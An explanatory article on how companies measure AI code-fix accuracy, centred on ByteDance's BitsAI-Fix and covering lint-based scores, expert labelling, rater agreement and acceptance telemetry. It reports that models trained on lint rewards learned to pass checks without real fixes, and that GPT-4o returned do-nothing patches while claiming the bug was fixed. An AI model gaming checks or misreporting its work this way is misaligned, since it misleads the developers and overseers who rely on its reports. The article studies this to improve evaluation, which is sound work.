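# Expert labels and acceptance rates as measures of AI code-fix accuracy

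## What an AI code fix is, and when it is correct

An AI code fix, or patch, is a change to existing code that an AI system proposes to remove a stated problem, such as a crash, a failing test or a security hole. Often the problem is a lint error, which a tool reports after scanning the code without running it. Many companies run these tools, called linters or static analysers, on every change, and the warnings arrive faster than engineers can clear them. A language model is well suited to this backlog because most of the problems are small and the tool has already found the line.

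*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. More than 5,000 ByteDance developers have used the system's fixes, on more than 12,000 separate issues. For this one system, the paper reports an automatic test score, engineers' verdicts on real fixes, and the number of fixes that developers adopted.

### One fix from start to finish

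A ByteDance developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review. A linter scans the code and warns, for example, that a function ignores a possible error. The warning gives the location, so BitsAI-Fix does not have to find the fault. It uses a parser to extract the smallest complete unit of code around the line, usually a function, and adds the definitions of whatever that code refers to directly. It then sends this excerpt and the warning to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a language model that Li and colleagues had trained further for the task. The model returns a search-and-replace patch, which gives the lines to find and the lines that replace them.

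BitsAI-Fix then applies the patch and reruns the lint scan. If the original warning is still there, the model tries again, up to three times by default. A patch that clears the scan appears on the pull request page next to the old code, with an explanation. The developer can accept, edit, reject, or ignore it. One button queues the patch for the next commit (a change saved to the project's history), and another copies it to the clipboard. Most developers preferred to make the change in their own editor, so ByteDance turned to diff matching, which counts a fix as adopted when the proposed change appears in the code the developer later submits.

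Companies judge AI code-fix systems mainly by expert labels and acceptance telemetry. An expert label is an experienced engineer's judgement, against written criteria, of whether a fix is correct. Labelling a sample of fixes gives an estimate of accuracy, which is the share of all generated fixes in a stated population that are correct by a stated standard. Acceptance telemetry automatically records what developers did with a fix, such as clicking, copying, committing or merging it. These records give an acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted fixes divided by a stated denominator, such as fixes generated, shown or opened. At ByteDance, senior engineers labelled production fixes and telemetry counted adoptions.

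Expert labels and acceptance rates would agree if developers accepted every correct fix and no wrong one. In practice, the gap between them depends on the share of correct fixes that developers accept (the accept-if-correct rate, s) and the share of wrong fixes that they accept (the accept-if-wrong rate, f). All of these numbers can change with the case mix, which is the proportions of easy and hard problems among the fixes measured.

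### Standards a fix can meet

The definition of accuracy above leaves the standard open, and the choice matters a good deal. At least five are in use:

- The code compiles and the warning is gone. A machine can settle this without help.
- The program otherwise behaves as it did before. Tests can check this, but only for the behaviour they exercise.
- The patch repairs the real cause of the problem, as opposed to the symptom that the tool happened to report.
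- The patch changes nothing that it did not need to change.
- A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, would merge it.

Some patches meet all of these criteria. In one case that Li and colleagues present, a program written in Go, ByteDance's main language, treated a value as a particular type without handling the possibility that it was another type. If it had been, the program would have hit a panic, Go's term for a run-time failure that crashes the whole program unless some code catches it. BitsAI-Fix added a check that returns an ordinary error instead. Few engineers would dispute this fix, because it removes the potential crash and valid inputs behave as before.

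In another case, the linter warned of a possible integer overflow because the code read an image's width from text as a full-size integer and then converted it to a smaller type, which can turn a large number into a wrong one. The patch fixed this soundly by switching to a conversion function with a 32-bit limit, which returns an error when the number does not fit. But the patch also reworded an error message in the log and inserted a return statement, and the developer rejected it. Li and colleagues treat this as a case of excess, and they later confined the system's edits to the lines that the warning concerned. The added return statement also seems to change the code's behaviour, however. The old code logged a malformed width and carried on, while the new code stops and returns nothing. Stopping may be better, but nobody had asked for the change, and a lint scan does not check whether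 it is right.

The panic-recovery case is harder to score. A scheduler ran its main loop in a goroutine, Go's lightweight version of a thread, without code to catch a panic, so any panic in the loop would have crashed the whole process. BitsAI-Fix added code that catches the panic and logs it. Li and colleagues count this as a success that made the system more robust. It is a success under the linter's rule, because the stated problem was the missing recovery code, but any bug in the loop that might cause a panic is still there.

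Go programmers disagree about whether such code helps. In *Goroutine panic recovery*, a thread on the language's mailing list, Claus (2025) asked whether catching panics this way is bad practice. Ian Lance Taylor, a longtime developer of Go, replied that a panic can in practice leave data and locks in an inconsistent state, so a program that recovers and continues becomes unpredictable. He did not object to catching a panic to log it, provided the program does not then try to carry on as normal. Another participant, Robert Engels, objected that careful clean-up code can keep the state consistent. Taylor agreed but said most Go code is not written that carefully.

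Whether the scheduler patch is correct depends on what happens after the log entry. Go does not resume a function at the point where it panicked. If the recovery code wraps the whole loop, the loop ends, and the process keeps running but schedules nothing until something restarts the scheduler. A crash would be easier to notice, but it would also stop whatever else the process was doing, and a team may reasonably prefer a log entry to an outage. Two competent engineers could therefore label this patch differently, and both would be right by their own standard.

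When a warning is a false alarm, the correct fix may be to leave the code unchanged. A static analyser matches patterns, and sometimes the code that matches is fine. This is rare for simple rules, such as those against unused imports, but it can be the usual outcome for subtler ones. Of the 200 real-world warnings about Android kernel drivers used for evaluation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that a developer at the Chinese technology company Tencent needs 10 to 20 minutes to inspect a single alarm. Linters allow for false alarms. The *User Guide* for Fixit, a Python linter, tells programmers to mark a false positive with a "lint-ignore" comment and leave the code as it is. The BitsAI-Fix workflow has no step for deciding that a warning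 is mistaken, and its retry loop is designed only to produce a clean scan.

Trying to clear a warning can do damage when the warning is wrong for the task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed analyser alerts to three language models while the models were writing new programs. One benchmark specification required a web server to accept connections on all network addresses, a setting that a common security rule flags. The prompt included an instruction to put the task ahead of the alert, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Removing it clears the alert but typically leaves a server that nobody can reach. A system that patches existing code creates the same pressure if it discards every patch until the warning disappears.

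Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured the harm done when a model acting as reviewer raises the false alarm. Six models judged short Python and Java programs and had to explain the fault and propose a fix whenever they rejected one. They produced 406 usable fixes for programs labelled "correct". When Farrag ran each fix against the tests for its task, 335 passed, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% did harm (95% confidence interval 9.9% to 25.0%). Some of these programs later turned out to have real defects. Excluding them raises the share to 28.9%, or 35 of 121 fixes, with a wide interval of 14.1% to 43.7%. Where the original program was sound, even the fixes that passed were at best unnecessary.

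The merge standard covers all of these considerations and adds the reviewer's taste. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. When the maintainers requested changes, they had to say whether the main reason was that the patch failed at its core task, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The patches were written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades by running tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and approved only 68%, so METR reports its scores relative to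 that figure. The merge standard is closer to what a company wants than a clean scan, but it is much noisier.

### What ByteDance's automatic score measures

Before and during deployment, Li and colleagues needed a score that they could compute without asking anyone. They called it fix accuracy and defined it over a test set of N code samples:

Fix accuracy = (I(S₁) + I(S₂) + … + I(S_N)) / N

Here I(Sᵢ) equals 1 if the patch for sample i compiles and passes the original lint scan, and 0 otherwise. This measures accuracy by the weakest of the five standards above. Another score, redundancy, is the share of samples for which the model wrote more search-and-replace blocks than there were lint errors. The test set had 2,271 samples of Go code covering 198 kinds of lint error.

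| Model | Fix accuracy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training | 53.76% | 10.00% |
| Same model, trained on example fixes | 65.48% | 9.25% |
| Same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.68% | 1.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, untrained for the task | 73.23% | 12.15% |

The increase from 53.76% to 84.68% means the model solved about 700 more of the 2,271 samples, which put a fairly small model ahead of much larger ones. Most of the increase came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for the better attempts. A patch earned 0.3 points for compiling and, on about 16,000 of the 20,000 training samples, the other 0.7 for making the lint error disappear. The test score counts the same two conditions, so it shows that the model became very good at meeting them but doesn't measure how many of the passing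 patches an engineer would call correct.

Li and colleagues write that compiling and scanning cannot guarantee that a fix is right, and that a model trained on those signals tends to produce changes that pass the checks "rather than truly correct fixes". For example, if the warning is that a function ignores an error, a patch can assign the error to Go's blank identifier, which discards the value. The code compiles and, with many linters' default settings, the warning disappears, but the error is still unhandled. They used the scan in place of real tests because building and running a large industrial project for every attempt would have taken too long. To address the problem, they added about 4,000 samples from the live system that had a reference patch based on what developers had done, and rewarded the model for producing similar patches.

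The redundancy score has a similar limitation, because it counts blocks rather than individual edits. The overflow patch made its needless changes on lines right beside the necessary one, so it could have fitted into a single block and counted as concise. The penalty for surplus blocks did lower the score, to 1.72%, compared with 7.62% for an otherwise similar reward without the penalty.

A separate experiment suggests how much a clean scan can differ from a real repair. Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of feeding alerts to a model, on tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in 12 of 12 comparisons. They then assessed security independently of the analysers, using a model judge that they had checked against human annotators. By the judge's assessment, the share of programs that were both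 working and secure rose significantly in only 2 of the 12. Part of the explanation is that many alerts were false positives. The judge found that 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged were secure, and clearing the alerts on those programs improves the score without improving security.

### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Unlike a lint scan, tests run the program, and most developers would trust a patch more if it had passed the project's test suite. But wrong patches pass test suites too, and many do when the tests do not cover the behaviour at issue.

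*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 real commits from eight open-source C projects, 187 of them bug fixes and 25 small new features. Each commit changed a single function, and the bug fixes changed a median of 4 lines. For each commit, the models received the old file, the name of the function and the original commit message, and had one attempt each. Chong and colleagues checked the patches with a static analyser and with the project's test suite if it had one. Two PhD students then independently inspected every patch and agreed on all of them. They compared each patch with the human version and traced it by hand with inputs that triggered the bug.

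GPT-4o, the best of the three models, passed 124 of the 143 test suites that could run on its patches, or 87%. The inspectors judged 69 of its 212 patches correct, or 33%. These percentages have different denominators, but the counts are enough to establish that more than half of the passing patches were wrong. Nine of the 69 correct patches were for a project with no test suite, so at most 60 of the 124 passing patches were correct and at least 64 were wrong. In the video software FFmpeg, all 56 suites passed, but only 10 of the 75 patches were correct.

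Wrong patches can pass the tests because developers often commit a bug fix without adding a test for the bug, so the suite checks only what already worked. A patch that does nothing will pass such a suite. GPT-4o returned 15 of these, at least one with a statement that the problem was fixed. Another 14 were partial fixes, including one that repaired a memory leak in only one of the two places that needed it. The largest group, 76 patches, were incorrect attempts at a fix. The 33% is a poor guide to what current systems achieve, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models had only one try, but the weakness in the test suites does not depend on the model. Lint errors are also easier to fix than most of these bugs, so there should be fewer wrong patches for a check to miss.

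Sometimes the check itself is broken. Farrag audited the public benchmarks behind the review study and found that the released code for one of them, MBPP, defined its test assertions but never called them. Every program that loaded had therefore passed, including 252 meant as examples of buggy code. Once Farrag called the assertions, none of the 252 passed. Stronger tests still missed some errors. Of the programs that survived the audit as "correct", 79 later failed on valid inputs that the tests did not include.

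A well-chosen test should help if the trouble lies in untested behaviour, and *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. The paper studied repairs that programs need after an upgrade to the language or software they depend on. Such upgrades can change a result without causing an error. In one example, a priority level that used to print as a name now prints as the number 3. The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiment, the possible repairs came from a fixed menu of code fragments they had written, so they could run every option and check it against hidden inputs that defined the right behaviour. They then measured how many of the wrong repairs an automatic release check would let through.

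With typical inputs only, the check released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge-case input, written from the release note for the change, cut that to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs blocked stayed at 1.0%. Chen and colleagues warn that the 41.0% figure is specific to that menu. When they enlarged the menu, the typical-input check released 27.8% of the wrong repairs, and the edge case still cut that to 4.5%. Neither starting figure is an estimate of how often wrong model-written fixes pass the check in general.

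A further experiment comes closer to that question because the models wrote whole programs themselves. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, the share released fell from 0.517 to 0.114 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.653 to 0.113 for qwen3.6, both open models. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model and the strongest of the three, the share fell only from 0.713 to 0.481. That last result rests on just 23 wrong programs out of 199 that ran, too few for a firm conclusion. If it holds, it is a problem for anyone who relies on automatic checks, because the stronger model made fewer mistakes but they were harder to catch.

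## Expert labelling and how reliable it is

Lint scans and tests both let wrong fixes through, so companies that want to know their system's accuracy usually ask experienced engineers to judge a sample. Researchers who study program repair do the same, and many treat the engineers' verdicts as the ground truth for checking everything else. The result is still an estimate, because two engineers can disagree about the same fix, both can overlook a defect, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different percentage.

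### The labelling procedure

A careful labelling exercise has seven steps.

1. Define the population. The team decides which fixes the estimate will describe, such as every fix that the system generated for Go code in March. Developers at ByteDance see only fixes that have cleared a lint scan, so accuracy should be higher among the fixes shown than among all those generated.

2. Draw a random sample. If engineers label only the fixes that somebody complained about, the result describes those fixes and nothing else. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which studies whether AI patches respect a project's design rules, drew 318 patches at random from 1,842 for human checking. The standard formula gives that number for a margin of at most five percentage points either way.

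3. Write the criteria. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, describe how a team at Google wrote a rubric for each bug, with the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable ones. One bug came from a new variable in a C++ class that no code had given a starting value. The rubric required the patch to set a particular default where the class defines the variable, and ruled out a workaround in the test. A pilot round helps to find unclear criteria. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI fixes to cloud configuration files, used 10 cases for this.

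4. Hide the model version. An engineer who knows that a patch came from the new model may expect it to be better. The team should also hide whether the developer accepted the fix, because the label could otherwise end up partly copying the telemetry.

5. Have two people label each fix independently. For Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, pairs of annotators with 3 to 5 years' experience labelled 1,756 explanations that AI repair systems had given for their patches. The annotators completed a tutorial first, had the human developer's fix for comparison, and could answer "unsure" if they did not know.

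6. Settle disagreements. Nguyen Tung and colleagues brought in a third annotator, with more than five years' experience, whenever the first two disagreed or one was unsure. The team should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because only the originals show how often people disagreed.

7. Report the accuracy with an interval, the number of labels, and the level of agreement.

Labelling time depends mostly on how much the labellers check. Nguyen Tung and colleagues recorded an average of 183 seconds per label, or 178 hours in total. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), annotators had to read execution logs as well as code to check an AI judge's verdicts on coding agents' work, and they averaged one task an hour. Two engineers who each label the same 100 fixes would need about ten hours between them at three minutes a label, or 200 hours at an hour a label. Most lint fixes are short, so they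 should take closer to three minutes each.

Checking some of the labels a second time takes comparatively little work. A second researcher on the *SWE-Cycle* team re-examined 48 cases without seeing the first verdicts and found one error. This is reassuring, but one error in 48 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 11%.

### What seniority adds

A senior engineer on the team that owns the code knows things that the patch does not show. In the ByteDance overflow case, whether the function should stop on a malformed image width depends on what the rest of the program requires of it. In the panic-recovery case, a labeller needs to know whether anything restarts the scheduler. A newcomer could find these things out, but it would probably take more than three minutes.

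Some indirect evidence supports the value of this knowledge. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewing agents on pull requests that each contained a known bug. The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code than on open-source projects, partly because more of the private bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Human reviewers from outside the team are presumably limited in a similar way. The Google raters were experienced engineers but had not written the code they judged, which Shi and colleagues list as a weakness of their study.

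Years of experience seem to matter less. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small Java or Python programs with planted problems. More experienced developers were not significantly more likely to find the problems. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Because the programs were new to all the developers, it tested general experience, not familiarity with a codebase.

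Senior labellers, too, usually read the code without running it. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) took labels that the builders of repair tools had assigned by reading patches and compared them with the results of automatically generated tests. The tests exposed four wrong patches that the builders had not caught. The builders had labelled one of these correct and had been unable to decide on the other three.

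However, generated tests cannot replace labellers. Two test generators together caught only 51 of the 152 patches that most of the study's independent labellers judged wrong. Labellers who can run the code should both read it and run it.

### The labels at ByteDance

ByteDance ran BitsAI-Fix as a small pilot until May 2025 and retrained the model every week on developer feedback. Senior engineers labelled production fixes during the pilot, and Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 73.70% to 84.80%. This is better evidence of improvement than a lint scan score because people judged fixes to real code.

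It is hard to say how much better, because Li and colleagues do not report how many fixes were labelled, what the criteria were, how many engineers did the labelling, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which week's model had produced a fix. If the sample was only about 100 fixes a week, a rise of 11 points is at the edge of what chance could produce. If the engineers knew that the team was retraining the model to improve it, they may have become more generous, and labelling standards can also drift unintentionally. The series ends with the pilot, so it does not show how accurate the fixes were after ByteDance extended the system to nearly all its active repositories.

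The final figure of 84.80% and the trained model's 84.68% on the offline test measure different things, so their closeness doesn't mean that one confirms the other. The offline score is the percentage of patches that pass the automatic checks, on a test set spread across many kinds of lint error. The labels are engineers' judgements of fixes to whatever errors came up in production, where some kinds are presumably far more common than others.

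The two figures may describe different stages of the process. Li and colleagues do not say which fixes the engineers labelled. If the engineers labelled fixes that developers had seen, the lint scan had already filtered them, so nearly all would have passed the offline standard, and the engineers still judged about one in seven wrong.

### Sampling error

Even perfect labellers would give an uncertain answer, because they see only some of the fixes. For a random sample of n fixes, of which a share p are correct, the usual 95% margin of error is:

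Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 labels and 80% measured accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.078, or about 8 percentage points either way. If a team repeated the sampling and labelling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy.

| Labels | Margin at 80% accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
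| 50 | 11.1 points | 68.9% to 91.1% |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 76.1% to 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Detecting a change between two months takes more labels than estimating either month alone, because both estimates have errors.

The simple formula works badly for small samples with very high or very low accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs in their benchmark by hand and found that 37, or 92.5%, were valid. The formula would put the upper limit at an impossible 100.7%. They used the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, and got 80.1% to 97.4%.

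Both formulas assume that the fixes are independent. But a model may repeat the same mistake in most of its fixes for a lint rule, so 100 labels that cover only a few rules provide less information than 100 independent labels would. A team can reduce this problem by limiting how many fixes it takes from each group, as Shi and colleagues did by taking at most three patches per bug.

### How often labellers agree

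The margin of error says nothing about whether the labels are right. The usual check is to have two people label the same fixes and see how often they agree, but the raw percentage is misleading. Two people who each called 80% of fixes correct at random, without looking at the code, would still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two engineers label the same 100 fixes as follows:

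| | Engineer B: correct | Engineer B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: correct | 70 | 10 |
| Engineer A: wrong | 10 | 10 |

The two experts agree on 80 of the 100 fixes, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each calls 80% of the fixes correct, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. That is "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40) on a widely used scale that Le and colleagues reproduce. The higher bands are "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60), "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80).

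Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect fixes. If each engineer had called half of the fixes correct and they had still agreed on 80, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Kappa can therefore fall as a system improves and most of its fixes become correct, even if the engineers disagree no more often. The number of possible labels also affects kappa. The main pair of annotators for *TerraProbe*, who used more detailed categories, agreed 88.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.81. The same raw agreement in the original example would give a kappa of only 0.63.

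Small samples make kappa uncertain. *TerraProbe* is based on 30 cases. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, reports a kappa of 0.20 for one labelling category, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.42, so the true agreement could be anything from almost none to moderate.

A firmer figure comes from the 1,756 explanations that Nguyen Tung and colleagues collected, where kappa was 0.78, which corresponds to agreement on roughly nine in ten. However, the annotators were judging explanations, not patches, and could compare each one with the developer's real fix. Labellers of production fixes often can't do this, because nobody has fixed the problem yet.

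To measure agreement on patches, Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to label 189 patches from eight repair tools that predate language models. Five developers labelled each patch, with the human fix available for comparison. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), and the average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69. The researchers later asked some of the developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Five of the eight who replied changed their label to match the majority. Many of the disagreements were probably slips, which is unsurprising given that each developer had at most an hour for 27 patches.

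The same study gives a reason to choose labellers who did not build the system. Le and colleagues compared the majority verdicts with the labels that tool builders had published for the same patches, and 89% matched. In 12 cases the verdicts were opposite, and in 10 of those the builders had called the patch correct. The builders' errors leaned towards leniency, but this does not prove favouritism, because they had also labelled competitors' patches.

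Agreement is much lower when labellers set their own criteria. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three engineers judged 52 patches for five bugs, all of which made a failing test pass. Each engineer first wrote a rubric for each bug. Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for three or more labellers, was 0.31. Each engineer then judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, and kappa between their first and second verdicts was between 0.35 and 0.49. So engineers who switched rubrics disagreed with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as they had disagreed with each other. When the three engineers agreed on a shared rubric for each bug and gave it to three new raters, kappa rose to 0.66.

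Shared rubrics did not end the disagreements. On a larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs, three raters were unanimous on 81, or 70.4%. The researchers examined the other 34:

| Main reason for disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| A rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| Raters disagreed about unnecessary changes | 9 |
| The rubric was unclear | 8 |
| Raters disagreed about whether the code worked | 2 |

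A second labeller can catch errors like the 15 oversights. The nine disputes about unnecessary changes are matters of policy, and the ByteDance overflow patch would have raised the same question. Shi and colleagues suggest a blanket rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. This would make the labels more consistent but lower the measured accuracy of any system that tends to tidy up nearby code. If a company adopts such a rule halfway through a series of measurements, measured accuracy will drop even though the fixes are no worse.

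High agreement also does not guarantee that the labels are correct, because labellers who follow a bad rubric will agree on the wrong answer. In Shi and colleagues' larger study, a language model drafted the rubrics and engineers then edited them. In 10 of the 50 drafts, the engineers loosened requirements that fitted the known human fix too closely and would have excluded other valid fixes. Labellers who faithfully followed the unedited versions of those drafts would have had a high kappa even though they rejected correct patches.

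### METR's test of maintainers

All these studies compare people who labelled the same patches for the same project. METR's March 2026 study of open-source maintainers is a harder test and the best evidence on how noisy expert review can be, because it includes code that the projects had already accepted.

METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. It uploaded patches to private copies of older versions of the projects. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any pull request, without knowing which came from an AI. They could not run the projects' automated checks on such old code, but they knew the patches had passed a grader that runs tests. METR also told them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

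The 296 AI patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their scores are now out of date. The reviewers rejected about one in three of the 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and that result is still relevant. With so few patches, the 95% interval for the 68% approval rate runs from about 54% to 80%.

Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. A project's standards change over the years, and the original reviewers could ask questions and run the tests. The rejections also seem to have been mostly about details, though a yes-or-no label still records each one as a failure. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there.

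METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score from the automatic grader was 24.2 percentage points higher than their average score from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic grader. It checked this assumption on patches for 27 issues, and the grader had rejected valid work on only one issue.

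The standard error of 2.7 is too small because METR did not allow for the uncertainty in the baseline. The two published gaps imply that the adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the true baseline were 54%, and about 29 points if it were 80%. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the grader in either case. The adjustment also relies on two uncertain assumptions, that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected merged human ones and that they never approve a bad patch.

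The maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, so an early patch could have influenced how they judged a later one. To limit this, METR sent the patches in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and then tested whether the approval rate changed from wave to wave. It rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, which shows no sign of an ordering effect, though a moderate one could have gone undetected.

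METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, and it is too weak to support the claim that automatic scores increasingly overstate progress.

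The study is also limited to 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and three of its 12 projects, and it gave the models no chance to revise a patch after feedback, which a human contributor would have. The gap between grader and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one maintainer in the study, nobody can tell whether its gap was larger because the patches were worse or because the reviewer was stricter. The same problem arises in any company where one senior engineer does all the labelling.

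A company can create a baseline like METR's with little extra work by mixing human fixes it already trusts into the labelling queue, without telling the labellers which they are. If the labellers reject a third of those fixes, an AI system's accuracy of 65% is almost as high as the 67% that the trusted human fixes scored.

### Defects that labellers miss

METR's baseline shows how often reviewers reject code that was good enough to merge. The opposite error, approving a wrong fix, is harder to measure because somebody has to find the defect first.

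One way to measure how many defects reviewers miss is to plant some in the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. That rate can't be applied directly to a five-line lint fix, because the developers were reviewing whole programs and some of the problems concerned the code's structure rather than its behaviour. But it does show that competent people can miss many problems even when they are looking for them.

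Another way is to trace bugs back to the pull request that introduced them. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark that includes bugs reported only after the code was merged, so the original review had not stopped them. The best AI agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had only the pull request and the repository as it stood at the time. It identified 64.2% of these bugs in its first five comments, so most of them were detectable during review. But the benchmark contains only pull requests with known bugs, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all reviews miss a bug.

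When labellers miss defects, a system looks more accurate than it is. If 20 of 100 fixes are wrong and the labellers catch only 10 of those, the measured accuracy will be 90% instead of 80%. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A second labeller helps little if both miss the same defects.

An AI review could help labellers find more, but it matters when they see it. In the planted-defect experiment, some developers received a review by GPT-4 before they started. The review listed 42% of the planted problems on average, yet these developers also finished with a median of 50%. They kept most of what the AI had found, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and added little. Today's models would give labellers a better start. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of bugs that the best agent caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February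 and July 2026. But labellers may well still concentrate on the lines the AI mentions.

The obvious remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's analysis. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that used this approach to count how many of the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro were broken, for example because the tests rejected valid solutions. After an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, five trained engineers reviewed each one and formed their own view before reading the AI analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review of the same 286 tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. The difference of almost seven points came entirely from the way the two groups worked.

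It also helps to record what labellers noticed along with their verdicts. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, one setting of Anthropic's Haiku model approved 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews, possibly because it treated the behaviour in question as something the issue did not require. A human labeller can do the same, and a label of "correct" does not show whether they missed the defect or saw it and let it pass. More careful checking would help if they missed it, but if they let it pass, the labelling criteria need to be clearer.

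## Acceptance telemetry and what it counts

Senior engineers can label a few hundred fixes, while telemetry can cover every fix a system produces at almost no extra cost. However, telemetry records what developers did, and companies use "acceptance" for at least seven different events. The table lists them roughly in order of how far they commit the developer. A false positive here is a fix that telemetry counts as accepted although nobody used it, and a false negative is a fix that somebody used but telemetry missed. Neither definition depends on whether the fix was correct, so a wrong fix that a developer merges is not a false positive when telemetry counts it as accepted.

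| Event | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | A developer likes the fix but never applies it | A developer applies the fix without rating it |
| Click on "adopt" | A developer clicks, then undoes the change before submitting | A developer makes the same change in an editor |
| Copy | A developer pastes the fix to try it out, then deletes it | A developer reads the fix and types it by hand |
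| Matching change in submitted code | A developer writes the same edit without having seen the fix | A developer renames a variable or drops a line |
| Changed line near a comment | A developer edits the line for another reason | The fix adds new lines and leaves the old one alone |
| Merge | A developer rewrites the fix before merging it | No reviewer gets to it, or the team drops the pull request for other reasons |
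| Survival after some weeks | The fix remains only because nobody has looked at the code since | A developer removes the fix in an unrelated clean-up |

Merging a fix commits a developer to far more than clicking to accept it does, but a merge also depends on more factors besides the fix itself, such as whether a reviewer had time.

### Ratings, clicks and copies

Developers rarely rate what a tool gives them. Google's AutoCommenter comments on code that departs from the company's best-practice guides. Developers can respond with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers can also click "Please fix". According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and 2% of its warnings in the editor received any of these responses.

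Google's team calculated the share of responses that were positive, meaning a thumbs-up or a "Please fix". To check the result, they asked 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 comments that had received responses, without showing them the responses. The raters found 60% of the comments useful, compared with 54% according to the original responses. The totals are close, but the two groups may still have disagreed about individual comments. The check also doesn't cover the large majority of comments, which nobody rated.

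Li and colleagues at ByteDance stopped counting clicks on "Adopt" because developers who worked in their own editors rarely clicked it. A low count could mean that the fixes were bad or that developers were using them without clicking, and the data could not show which. There were also too few clicks to provide the examples the team wanted for retraining the model.

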